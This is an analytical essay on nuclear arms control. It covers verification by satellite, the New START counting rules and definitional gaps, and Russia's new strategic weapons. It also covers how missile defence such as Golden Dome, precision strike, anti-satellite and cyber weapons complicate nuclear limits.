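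By the early 1970s, long-range missiles and space rockets had diverged. The superpowers now put their long-range missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger, still burned liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. American analysts could easily tell the two apart in a 1971 estimate. During SALT I the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the 1972 agreement limited missile launchers, which were the largest parts of the system and the easiest to count from above. This left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

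Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which let each side check compliance with a deal by itself. CIA director Richard Helms said in 1972 that photo-reconnaissance satellites were the primary means of verifying SALT. In another study with Volpe, Vaynman gives more weight to the rockets, noting that the 1971 estimate attributed the new clarity to differences between the rockets and their facilities, not to sharper pictures.

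These explanations seem to me complementary.

Observers could recognize a silo only if they could photograph it, and a sharper photograph of a shared launch pad would not have shown them what the next rocket was for. Launch sites and photography changed in the same years, so we cannot tell from this case which change mattered more.

The Soviet Union had also caught up. A freeze in 1964 would have locked it into an inferior position, but by SALT I the two forces were roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe accept that parity made limits more attractive, but argue that it cannot explain why the earlier talks ran into trouble over information. The change in the balance could explain this if Soviet leaders disliked the freeze itself and used inspections as an excuse to refuse it.

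### Satellites and anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Until about 1970 satellites had few uses, and American analysts could generally tell a scientific satellite from a military one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verifying it. American officials thought they could rely on their own intelligence to detect violations, and a 1966 report judged that the Soviet Union would find it "extremely difficult" to conceal a programme to put bombs in orbit.

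During the 1970s both properties changed. Space stations, and later the American Space Shuttle, could approach and dock with other spacecraft, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage it. Soviet officials feared that the United States could convert the Shuttle to attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Meanwhile, armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses began using them for shipping and surveying.

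The superpowers tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time:

- **1978–79.** The Carter administration wanted a ban that it could verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon.
- **1981–82.** The Soviet Union made new proposals, and the Reagan administration rejected them, citing verification. Its 1984 report to Congress argued that some systems built for other missions could inevitably attack satellites, so nobody could verify a comprehensive ban. It added that inspections might disclose information that created "an unacceptable risk".
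- **1987–89.** American officials stressed the need for on-site inspections but would not accept the security risks of hosting them.

General hostility between the superpowers is the obvious alternative explanation for their failure to limit anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the first talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments signed SALT II that June. In the late 1980s, they devised elaborate inspections for missiles but still failed to agree on satellites. Hostility alone cannot account for that difference. But the United States may have wanted to keep its options for attacking satellites, which would have given it good reason to call a ban unverifiable. The 1984 report was written to defend a policy to Congress.

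The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit stayed in force even after space technology had moved from the best cell for arms control to the worst, perhaps because neither superpower much wanted to put bombs there. At least in this case, the growing difficulty of monitoring the technology prevented new limits but did not end the existing one.

Civilian spacecraft have since become better at approaching other craft closely. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2026) lists Northrop Grumman's Mission Extension Vehicles, which dock with ageing satellites to keep them in service, among current systems. The Aerospace Corporation (2024), an American research organisation, nevertheless argues that new technologies make the problem of verification in space solvable once negotiators break it into smaller parts, though political tensions could stall talks for years. Better tracking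 can show that one craft is approaching another, but not always why. This is one reason Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of equipment in the dead zone. But a violation of such limits may come to light only after it has done damage.

### Do better sensors help?

Better sensors make it easier to check compliance but also to find targets. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) therefore judges a new technology by three criteria: how much it improves unilateral monitoring, whether a state can demonstrate control over the information it gives away, and whether the technology makes weapons easier to hide. Vaynman applies these criteria to small satellites, drones, artificial intelligence and 3D printing.

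Unilateral monitoring has improved greatly. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how independent analysts used satellite images to reveal hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within two months in 2021. Silos are hard to hide because building them leaves so much evidence. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Radar satellites can now take images at night and through cloud, and algorithms can detect, classify and count aircraft at a base in those images. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, and simulations suggest that commercial satellites alone pass overhead often enough to observe it.

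Morić and Korda propose that states make their weapons easier for each other's satellites to observe, which they call "cooperative technical means". A state would open chosen silos when a satellite passed, paint identifying codes on its bombers, and uncover the top of a missile so that its rival could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads. The proposal gives the host good control over what its rival learns, because the host decides what to uncover and a camera several hundred kilometres away cannot measure a warhead precisely or determine what it is made of.

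Such a system would still miss things. In a commercial image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, Morić and Korda could not tell whether open submarine tubes held missiles or only protective seals. American government satellites can produce images about three times as sharp, but even a perfectly sharp image would not let analysts tell a real warhead from a good decoy. Current satellites also do not provide continuous coverage, so a state could probably move a few warheads unseen. Morić and Korda expect large violations to remain visible, which would probably be good enough for a ceiling of 1,550 warheads but not for a limit of ten.

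In *The Standstill Conundrum*, however, Gottemoeller (2021), the chief American negotiator of New START, warns that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines. States rely on these for their second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons they could still use after absorbing a first attack. Morić and Korda's plan partly accounts for this risk, since mobile launchers would display markings only at their bases and could patrol without them. But the satellites would still pass over the patrol areas.

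How far the benefits outweigh the harm probably depends on how often the sensors take images. To catch a 12-hour loading operation, a state needs an image every few hours. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so to destroy a moving launcher with one, a state needs to know the launcher's position almost continuously. Today's satellites are much better suited to counting silos and bombers than to tracking mobile launchers, so for now they probably help arms control more than they harm it. Morić and Korda look forward to continuous coverage, which could let inspectors follow warheads between storage sites. It would also make mobile launchers easier to attack. Refusing to sign a treaty would not protect a state's launchers, because its rivals could put the same satellites into orbit anyway.

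## How do new weapons escape limits that are still in force?

A state can grow stronger without violating an arms control treaty, even when satellites and inspectors confirm that it has no more missiles than the treaty allows. It can improve a capped weapon in a way the treaty doesn't limit, build a weapon that fits none of the treaty's definitions, or take advantage of a rule that counts a weapon as carrying far less than it can.

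### More warheads on the same launchers

SALT I's launcher ceilings left warheads free. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |

To exceed its 1972 number of submarine missile tubes, either state had to dismantle an equal number of older launchers. This effectively capped total launchers at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

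Both states then fitted their missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The agreement counted a silo as one launcher whether its missile had one warhead or ten, the number Moscow later declared for its SS-18, so both states could add warheads without breaking it. By rough estimates, the United States went from 6,000 long-range nuclear weapons in 1972 to 10,000 in 1980, and the Soviet Union from 2,500 to more than 6,000. Estimates vary, mainly because analysts assume different bomber loads.

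The negotiators knew about MIRVs when they agreed to freeze launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972), apparently a set of talking points for American officials, defends the freeze partly on the ground that a further Soviet build-up might soon have threatened the American "advantage in weapons". The United States was already putting MIRVs on its submarines. It could accept a Soviet lead in launchers because it led in warheads, and a ban on MIRVs would have given up that lead. The warhead lead shrank anyway, from more than two to one in 1972 to about three to two in 1980, as the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its own missiles, many of which were larger than American ones.

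Later agreements extended the limits to warheads in stages. The unratified SALT II agreement of 1979 set a separate ceiling for missiles with MIRVs and froze the number of warheads on existing types of land-based missile. START I, in 1991, capped warheads themselves at about 6,000 a side, 19 years after the first cap on launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2019) concludes that, because of MIRVs, the early agreements did little to shrink Soviet forces, whereas START I, together with Russia's shortage of money, cut deployed warheads sharply.

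### What New START counted

New START went further and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It also set a separate limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that this limit was meant to make breakout harder, since a state with many empty silos could quickly fill them.

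When a treaty counts actual loads, a half-empty missile counts for fewer warheads than it could carry. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent by loading more weapons onto the missiles and bombers it already has. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, filling the submarines could take months, and changing the land-based missiles could take several years. START I used agreed loads instead, so it could count warheads that a state had not put on board.

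New START's count of one warhead per bomber was a compromise. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so the rule for missiles, which counts the warheads actually loaded, would have given every bomber a count of zero. The American analysis defends counting fewer warheads than a bomber can carry, arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise attack and so tend to make the nuclear balance more stable.

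Suppose that Arden has 1,550 warheads on missiles and no bombers, while Belmar has 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers. The treaty counts each bomber as one warhead, so both countries are exactly at its limit of 1,550. Russia has about 60 bombers, which according to Kristensen and colleagues could together carry over 650 nuclear weapons. If Belmar's bombers are similar, it can deliver at least 2,140 weapons, 38 per cent more than the limit.

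The gap is even wider for the American bombers. Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *After New START*, estimate that the 46 nuclear-capable B-52s could carry up to 920 cruise missiles, but the treaty counted them as 46 warheads. But a state also needs weapons to load on its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia keeps only about 200 at its bomber bases, and *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) puts the number at American bases at about 300. With 200 weapons at hand, Belmar's real total would be 1,690, only 9 per cent over the limit. The counting rule left out a large capacity, but only a fairly small number of weapons ready for use.

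### Where the definitions stopped

New START limited "strategic offensive arms", which its negotiators specified by listing three kinds of weapon: land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. They defined each kind but not the phrase itself. A ballistic missile was one that followed a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path. A heavy bomber was one that could fly more than 8,000 kilometres without refuelling, or that carried nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

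A new model of any weapon the treaty defined was a "new type", and the limits applied to it automatically. A weapon of intercontinental range that met none of the definitions was a "new kind", and the limits applied only if both governments agreed.

Trachtenberg (2019), a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, announced five new nuclear weapons in March 2018, a month after Russia and the United States had met New START's limits. Russia has presented the weapons as a response to American missile defences. The treaty covered only two of the five.

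**Sarmat** is a very large silo-based missile that Russia is building to replace the Soviet-era SS-18, and it can probably carry up to ten warheads too. It met the treaty's definition of an intercontinental ballistic missile, so each deployed Sarmat would have used one of Russia's 700 places for deployed missiles and bombers, and every warhead aboard would have counted. Russia had planned to introduce it in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* lists only two confirmed successful flights, in April 2022 and May 2026, with at least three failures between them. *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that after the second success, the commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin that the first regiment could go on duty at Uzhur in Siberia by the end of 2026. That deployment may be under way. *Satellite photos reveal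 Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) describes a June satellite image of a silo at Uzhur that shows an empty loading vehicle, what looks like a discarded protective cover, and a crane of the kind Russia uses to install warheads, but not the missile.

Avangard is a glider that a long-range missile releases at great speed and that then manoeuvres through the atmosphere to its target. New START had no provisions on gliders, but Vaddi (2019), who had served on the American delegation to the treaty's commission, argues in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START* that Avangard fitted the treaty's definition of a re-entry vehicle, an object that can survive re-entry and deliver a weapon. The missile that carries it, an old SS-19, already counted under the treaty. Russia accepted this reading and showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019,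 as the Arms Control Association reported. A rocket designed solely to launch gliders might have been more contentious, since its payload would not follow a ballistic path for most of the flight. Russia says it has armed two regiments with Avangard, though Kristensen and colleagues could still see construction work at the second in March 2026.

Kinzhal is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, so it fell outside New START's limits on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. The treaty could have covered it only if the aircraft carrying it counted as a heavy bomber. Russia carries it on the MiG-31, an interceptor that did not qualify because its range is far below 8,000 kilometres and Kinzhal is not a cruise missile. Vaddi thinks this was the right result, because the missile and aircraft together form a regional weapon of a sort that New START's negotiators never meant to limit.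 The answer would have been less clear if Russia had put Kinzhal on its Tu-22M3 bomber, which can fly nearly 7,000 kilometres and may fly farther with new engines. Kinzhal is in service, and Russia has repeatedly fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads.

**Burevestnik** is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Melamed and Rusten (2019), in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, give its theoretical range as at least 23,000 kilometres. The treaty did not cover it because it flies under power through the air, unlike a ballistic missile, and is launched from the ground rather than from a bomber. Its test record is poor. Cole (2026), in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?*, cites a count of at least 13 tests since 2016 with two partial successes, followed by what seems to have been its first successful long flight in October 2025. Putin declared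 it ready for deployment two weeks later. Yet in August 2026 Nilsen (2026), in *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»*, reported ships and aircraft gathering near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, apparently for another season of tests. In March, workers had finished only four of the nine launcher garages at its suspected base.

**Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered intercontinental torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead, possibly a very large one. It is neither a missile nor an aircraft, and the treaty did not cover it either. Russia tested it in October 2025. Russia has one submarine built to carry it in the fleet and launched a second in November 2025. Each can reportedly carry six torpedoes. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that Poseidon was operational in March 2026, and Russia had scheduled it to reach the navy in 2027.

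### The clause on "new kinds"

Article V of New START gave either party the right to raise a new kind of weapon, such as Poseidon, in the treaty's commission. The American analysis of the treaty states that this clause was there "only for emphasis", because either party could already put any subject on the commission's agenda, and that a state did not have to delay deployment while the two sides talked.

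In 2010 it was the United States that wanted room for new weapons. Its negotiators said they would not regard future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as "new kinds" unless these met one of the treaty's existing definitions. According to Vaddi, officials told Senate hearings that year that a weapon would be a "new kind" only if it was nuclear-armed, had strategic range and did not already count under the treaty. Poseidon and Burevestnik meet all three conditions.

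By 2019 Russia had the new weapons, and it read the clause just as narrowly. Vladimir Leontyev, a Russian foreign ministry official, said that the treaty covered Sarmat and Avangard but that there was no chance of including the other three without amending it. In that case, Russia would bring its own list of American weapons to discuss, according to the Arms Control Association's *Moscow Expresses Frustration About U.S. Stance on New START*. He offered to discuss the three in a separate dialogue on strategic stability, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

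The Trump administration broadly agreed with Russia on the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) records that administration officials told the Senate in May 2019 that Russia's new kinds of weapons would not count under the treaty, and gave this as a reason to doubt that the treaty was sufficient. The narrow reading suited both governments, because it kept Russia's new weapons free of limits and gave American sceptics an argument against extending the treaty. Vaddi, and Melamed and Rusten, wanted to use the clause to open negotiations. But they too accepted that no new weapon would count until both sides agreed to it, and Vaddi expected Russia to want concessions in return.

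### Did the uncovered weapons hollow out the treaty?

American critics of New START argued that its format was outdated. Thompson (2019), then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Senate that the world had "moved on" from bilateral treaties covering limited types of nuclear weapons or only certain ranges of missiles. A better argument is that the treaty gave each side detailed information only about the weapons it covered. Every covered missile had its own identifying number, which American inspectors could use to follow it from factory to destruction. Russia's Burevestnik and Poseidon were not subject to notifications, inspections or agreed totals. Russia could have expanded a small uncovered force into a large one over twenty years, and the United States would have had to detect the growth without the treaty's help.

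The numbers stayed tiny, however. If both Poseidon submarines had a full load and each of Burevestnik's nine suspected launch pads had one missile, Russia would have 21 of these weapons. That would add 1.3 per cent to the roughly 1,596 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues estimate it has on long-range missiles. (Their estimate is slightly above the limit of 1,550, but they think Russia has kept to the limit, so the excess is probably an estimation error.) When New START expired in February 2026, independent analysts did not believe that Russia had yet fielded either system. On that evidence, Russia put no intercontinental-range weapon that the treaty did not cover into service during the treaty's full fifteen years.

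A few weapons could matter a lot if they did something that the capped forces could not. Burevestnik flies low and slowly, so it is poorly suited to destroying hundreds of American missiles before they can launch, and Poseidon, a torpedo, cannot reach silos in the middle of a continent. Both make more sense as weapons of retaliation, and Russia already has plenty of those. Melamed and Rusten leave open whether Poseidon might be used to kill an enemy's leaders in a surprise attack. In Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft (2024), *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the Russian scholar Nadezhda Arbatova writes that new weapons do not compare with the destructive power of the existing stockpiles, though their effect on the strategic balance needs more study.

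The largest gap in New START was that it did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 of these warheads, while the United States has about 100 tactical bombs deployed in Europe. According to a report that the Los Alamos Study Group circulated, Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that extending the limits would not constrain Russia "to the same way that it constrains us". If he was right, these older weapons are a much better reason than Poseidon not to extend the limits. But both governments knew about them in 2010, and Russia probably has somewhat fewer today than it had then. The treaty was therefore narrow from the start, and this gap is not evidence that new technology eroded it.

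SALT I is a stronger example of new weapons undermining limits that are still in force. MIRVs added thousands of warheads to the forces the agreement limited, without requiring more launchers. A state can improve a capped weapon across its whole force as fast as it can refit its missiles, while an entirely new weapon needs its own factories, bases, crews and many tests, which can take a long time, as they have for Burevestnik.

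### Did the limits themselves push states towards uncapped weapons?

A limit on one kind of weapon may lead states to build more of another, and SALT I partly had this effect with MIRVs. The American MIRV programme was already under way, but once the agreement froze the number of launchers, adding warheads was the obvious way to enlarge a missile force. The United States and the Soviet Union both did so for the rest of the 1970s.

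The case is weaker for Russia's new weapons. By Vaddi's figures, Russia had 524 deployed missiles and bombers in July 2019 out of the 700 it was allowed, so the ceiling on delivery vehicles was not holding it back. It was closer to the limit of 1,550 warheads, declaring 1,461 that July and 1,549 in September 2022. But developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, would be a very expensive way to add a dozen warheads when the counting rule already let Russia put more on its bombers at almost no cost. A wish for weapons that missile defences could not stop explains Poseidon and Burevestnik better than a wish for more warheads does.

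New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, but this generous rule did not produce a rush to build bombers either. The United States removed the nuclear capability of 30 B-52s, which could have carried 600 cruise missiles while counting as only 30 warheads. Each bomber also took up one of the 700 places allowed for deployed missiles and bombers, which presumably made bombers less attractive. Russia plans as many as 50 new Tu-160 bombers, but by early January 2026 its air force had received only two of the four due in 2025.

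New START's expiry offers a rough test of whether its limits drove Russia towards Burevestnik. If they did, Russia should have lost interest once they lapsed, since it could then have added warheads to ordinary missiles. Six months later, it was apparently preparing to fly Burevestnik again. This evidence is imperfect because Russia had indicated that it would keep to the old limits for the time being, and governments rarely abandon a weapon just after its first successful flight.

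## Why do missile defence, precision weapons, space and cyber systems obstruct nuclear limits?

A government can accept a cap on its nuclear missiles only if it expects enough of them to survive an attack and reach their targets. That depends partly on weapons the cap leaves out. A rival's conventional missiles may destroy launchers before they fire, its anti-satellite and cyber weapons may block warnings and orders, and its missile defences may shoot down the missiles that are launched. A state that is content with 300 warheads today may therefore find them too few in ten years, even if its rival has complied fully with the agreement.

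*The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that people who want arms control to produce stability treat effective missile defences as offensive weapons. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a crisis has a strong reason to fire them first.

### How 300 warheads can become three

Suppose Belmar has 300 warheads, each on its own missile, and Arden has 44 interceptors. The United States also has 44, split between Alaska and California, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. Each American interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it.

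Arden strikes first and destroys 80 per cent of Belmar's missiles, and Belmar fires the remaining 60. Arden aims two interceptors at each warhead, so it can engage 22 of them. If each interceptor has a 56 per cent chance of hitting, both miss 19 per cent of the time (0.44 × 0.44). Arden therefore stops about 18 warheads, and about 42 arrive.

Suppose Arden also has precision weapons that cut the share of Belmar's warheads that survive from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Belmar can then fire only 15 warheads, and Arden can aim two interceptors at each, so only about three get through. The interceptors that stopped 30 per cent of 60 warheads stop 81 per cent of 15. To fire 60 warheads again, Belmar would need an arsenal of 1,200, which a cap of 300 rules out.

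The calculation assumes that every surviving missile works, that one interceptor's miss does not make another miss more likely, and that Arden can recognise a warhead. Using two interceptors per target is realistic, since Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* describes a test that did so. The hit chance is less certain. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) lists 86 successes in 105 attempts, or 82 per cent, but that total includes systems built to stop shorter-range missiles.

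| Arden's defence | Arrivals if Belmar fires 60 | Arrivals if Belmar fires 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 |
| 44 interceptors, 56% hit chance | 42 | 3 |
| 44 interceptors, 82% hit chance | 39 | 0.5 |
| 44 interceptors, 56% hit chance, four perfect decoys per warhead | 56 | 11 |

Decoys work because a light balloon travels through space just as fast as a heavy warhead. If Arden cannot tell them apart, four decoys per warhead draw off four-fifths of its interceptors. In *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) credits the American system with stopping a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". It also warns that adversaries are developing new threats faster than the United States can build realistic test targets.

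Even after a successful precision strike, Arden would have only a 4 per cent chance of stopping all 15 warheads. No sensible leader would start a war on those odds. But with a hit chance of 82 per cent, Arden would have about a 61 per cent chance of stopping them all. Belmar does not know Arden's true hit chance, and cautious planners will probably assume it is high.

### The ABM Treaty, 1972–2002

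In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that he was under pressure to build missile defences and to add weapons that could penetrate Soviet defences. He expected that the Soviet Union would follow if he did so, at "colossal costs" to both countries and with little gain in security. Perkovich's *No Losers* credits this letter with starting the talks that led to SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

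The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement on the same day in May 1972. The ABM Treaty prohibited a defence of the whole country and allowed each state two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. Each side left most of its population exposed so that the other would have less reason to build more missiles. Both still added thousands of warheads over the next decade, though they might have added more if they had also had to overcome large defences.

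The American case for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was mainly about threats from countries other than Russia. In January 1991, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*, President George H. W. Bush announced plans for a defence against limited strikes. A commission chartered by Congress reported in 1998 that the United States had underestimated the missile threat, and a 1999 law committed the country to a national defence against limited attacks. The treaty with Moscow prohibited such a defence, even against North Korea. Perkovich writes that some officials were also attached to the idea of a world where defence dominates, although physics and economics favour the attacker.

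President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left in June 2002, although Russia was complying. The 44 interceptors the United States has today would fit under the treaty's ceiling of 100, but they would violate its ban on nationwide defence because they protect all fifty states.

Russia's main response came the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect, when it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Its parliament had made its approval of START II conditional on the ABM Treaty's survival. Abandoning START II let Russia keep its ten-warhead SS-18 missiles, which are a cheap way to overwhelm defences. But START II had not entered into force in nine years, so it was already in trouble before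 the American exit ended it.

### Golden Dome

For two decades the United States said its homeland defences were meant to stop small attacks. On 27 January 2025, President Donald Trump instead ordered a shield against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that hit a missile while its engines are still burning.

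Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The Pentagon now estimates $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system roughly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not published a design, so the CBO assumed one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes the assumed design as 7,800 satellites that could stop about ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together, backed by 180 long-range ground-based interceptors and several shorter-range layers. The CBO expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm this system.

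The defender needs so many satellites because they circle the Earth, and few are near the launch site at any moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate the number from how far each interceptor can travel before the missile's engines stop. They estimate that a Chinese DF-31 burns for about 190 seconds. If the defender takes 30 seconds to react and its interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second, the interceptor can reach 640 kilometres. If China built missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, which it could do without adding warheads, the reach would fall to 280 kilometres and the defender would need about five times as many satellites.

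Stein and colleagues conclude that covering China's silos would take at least several thousand interceptors, and tens of thousands under less favourable assumptions. The United States would also have to replace about a fifth of them every year as their orbits decayed.

The stated aim has since narrowed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would prioritise stopping attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks meant to kill national leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he expects to finish a first stage, built from existing systems, by 2028 and a second by 2035.

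Golden Dome's funding and testing are both at an early stage. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the programme received $24.4 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Republican majority pass spending without Democratic votes. The administration wants almost all of the next $17.5 billion to come the same way, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that this was unlikely. The first large-scale tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

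China seems to have been the first country to try intercepting a missile from orbit. *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites three people familiar with the test, who said that a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile in October 2026. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. The test may not have been a response to Golden Dome, since China launched the satellite only 14 months after Trump's order and had probably been designing it for longer.

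Russia and China jointly condemned Golden Dome as destabilising in May 2025. Eighteen months later, their leaders met Trump in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

The earlier calculation suggests that Golden Dome threatens Russia much more when combined with weapons that can destroy Russian missiles on the ground. If 20 per cent of 1,550 warheads survived an attack, Russia could fire 310. Today's 44 interceptors would stop about 18 of them, and the CBO's 180 ground-based interceptors would stop about 73, leaving 237. If only 5 per cent survived, Russia could fire 78, and about 15 would get past the 180 interceptors.

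### Precision weapons

According to *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020), Russia and China both believe that the United States wants to use accurate conventional weapons and missile defences to undermine their nuclear forces. A conventional attack on nuclear weapons would also force the victim to choose between accepting the loss and using nuclear weapons first.

Recent wars show that conventional weapons can destroy some nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and destroyed several long-range bombers. But those bombers were standing in the open, whereas silos are hardened and mobile launchers and submarines move. A typical cruise missile also takes almost two hours to fly 1,600 kilometres, which may give the victim time to notice the attack, though hypersonic gliders would shorten the warning. The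 wars so far give little reason to think that conventional weapons could destroy 95 per cent of a large and varied nuclear force.

A treaty could not easily count these weapons. The same cruise missile can hit a barracks or a missile launcher, and navies use such missiles too often to give them up. The launch tubes on American warships hold cruise missiles, interceptors and other weapons, so inspectors could not tell from the number of tubes how many of each a ship carries, and opening the tubes would reveal how it is armed. Acton and colleagues think that limiting sea-launched cruise missiles in a successor to New START would pose "insurmountable challenges". Nobody has a plausible way to count drones small enough to fit in a lorry either.

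### Anti-satellite weapons

Early-warning satellites detect missile launches and can give a state time to fire before the incoming warheads land. Without these satellites, the state might have to rely on the weapons that survived the strike. An attack on satellites could therefore reduce the number of warheads a state can fire back, even if the attacker's weapons for destroying missiles have not improved.

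States have already built much of what their rivals fear. Stein and colleagues note that Russia and China have tested missiles that destroy satellites by hitting them. By 2019, Russia said it had given at least five of its mobile-missile divisions a laser, Peresvet, meant to blind satellites that might be watching them. American officials say that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in low orbit. It is less clear that these weapons could stop a state from detecting an attack, because many early-warning satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, far above low orbit.

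Satellites that approach others for repairs were already a problem for negotiators in the 1970s and 1980s, and orbital interceptors add another problem. An interceptor that can hit a missile may also be able to hit a satellite, so a ban on orbital weapons that can attack satellites would probably cover the interceptors planned for Golden Dome. The United States would then have to give up part of its missile defence to accept the ban.

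Shiyan-33 also shows how hard such a ban would be to verify. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that after news of the test broke, the tracking company LeoLabs found "minor indications" of unusual behaviour on 2 September and 27 October, but could not clearly link them to a weapons test. Pictures that another company had taken from about 50 kilometres away showed solar panels and what seemed to be movable thrusters, but did not settle whether the satellite was armed. American officials apparently knew more, but proving a violation in public might have meant revealing how they knew.

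### Cyber attacks on command systems

A surviving missile is useless if its crew never receives the order to fire. If a cyber attack cut communications to half of Belmar's 60 surviving warheads, Belmar could fire only 30, and about 12 would arrive instead of 42.

The public evidence for this threat is thin. A government that had broken into a rival's nuclear command system would keep quiet about it, as would one that had found an intruder in its own. The Pentagon's testing office lists cyber attack among the five main challenges for American missile defence, and between October 2024 and July 2025 testers probed the missile defence system's command software and radars for weaknesses. This suggests that such military networks are realistic targets, but it does not show that anyone could stop a nuclear launch. Cyber attacks could also help a retaliating country by disabling its attacker's defences.

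Perkovich argues that no treaty could verifiably limit cyber weapons that threaten command systems. These weapons have no natural unit to count, and a state that showed one to an inspector would reveal the weakness it exploits, which the other side could repair. Perkovich thinks states can at most promise not to attack certain systems. Such a promise is hard to trust because spying on a network and preparing to disable it can look the same until the attack begins.

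### Do these systems really prevent agreement?

The United States and Russia have reached agreements despite American missile defences. In May 2002, after Bush had given notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, they signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. In 2010 they signed New START. The United States decided in 2013 to expand its planned force from 30 interceptors to 44, and completed the expansion by November 2017. Russia still met New START's limits on schedule in February 2018 and agreed to extend the treaty in 2021.

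Critics call Russia's complaints about missile defence a bargaining position. Putin's response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty supports them. In 2001 he called the exit a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia has also kept its own interceptors around Moscow.

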